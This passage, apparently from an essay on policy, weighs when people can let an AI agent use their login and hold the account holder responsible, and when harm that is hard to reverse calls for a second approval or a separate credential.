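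For much everyday work, this is sensible. If an office worker's agent wrongly claims a $40 refund, the supplier can reverse the refund and knows which customer to contact. Holding the account holder responsible gives her a reason to supervise the agent, and the supplier doesn't need to know how she does it.

But the lawyer may share her login because the court published a rule that allows it. A doctor can't waive the DEA's published rule against sharing by offering to take responsibility, and the clerk and her supervisor can't waive the company's two-approver rule by agreeing to share the blame.

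People are also held responsible only after the harm is done. A court can strike a bad motion and a lawyer can usually pay a fine, but a clerk probably can't repay $108,000, and a doctor's liability is little help to a patient who has already taken the wrong dose of an opioid. When harm is this hard to repair, a second signature or a separate token is worth the inconvenience because it can prevent the act.

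Where any harm would be small and easy to reverse, an employer or a service could copy the court's approach. It could state that account holders may let an agent use their login for specified tasks, and that they remain responsible for what the agent does.
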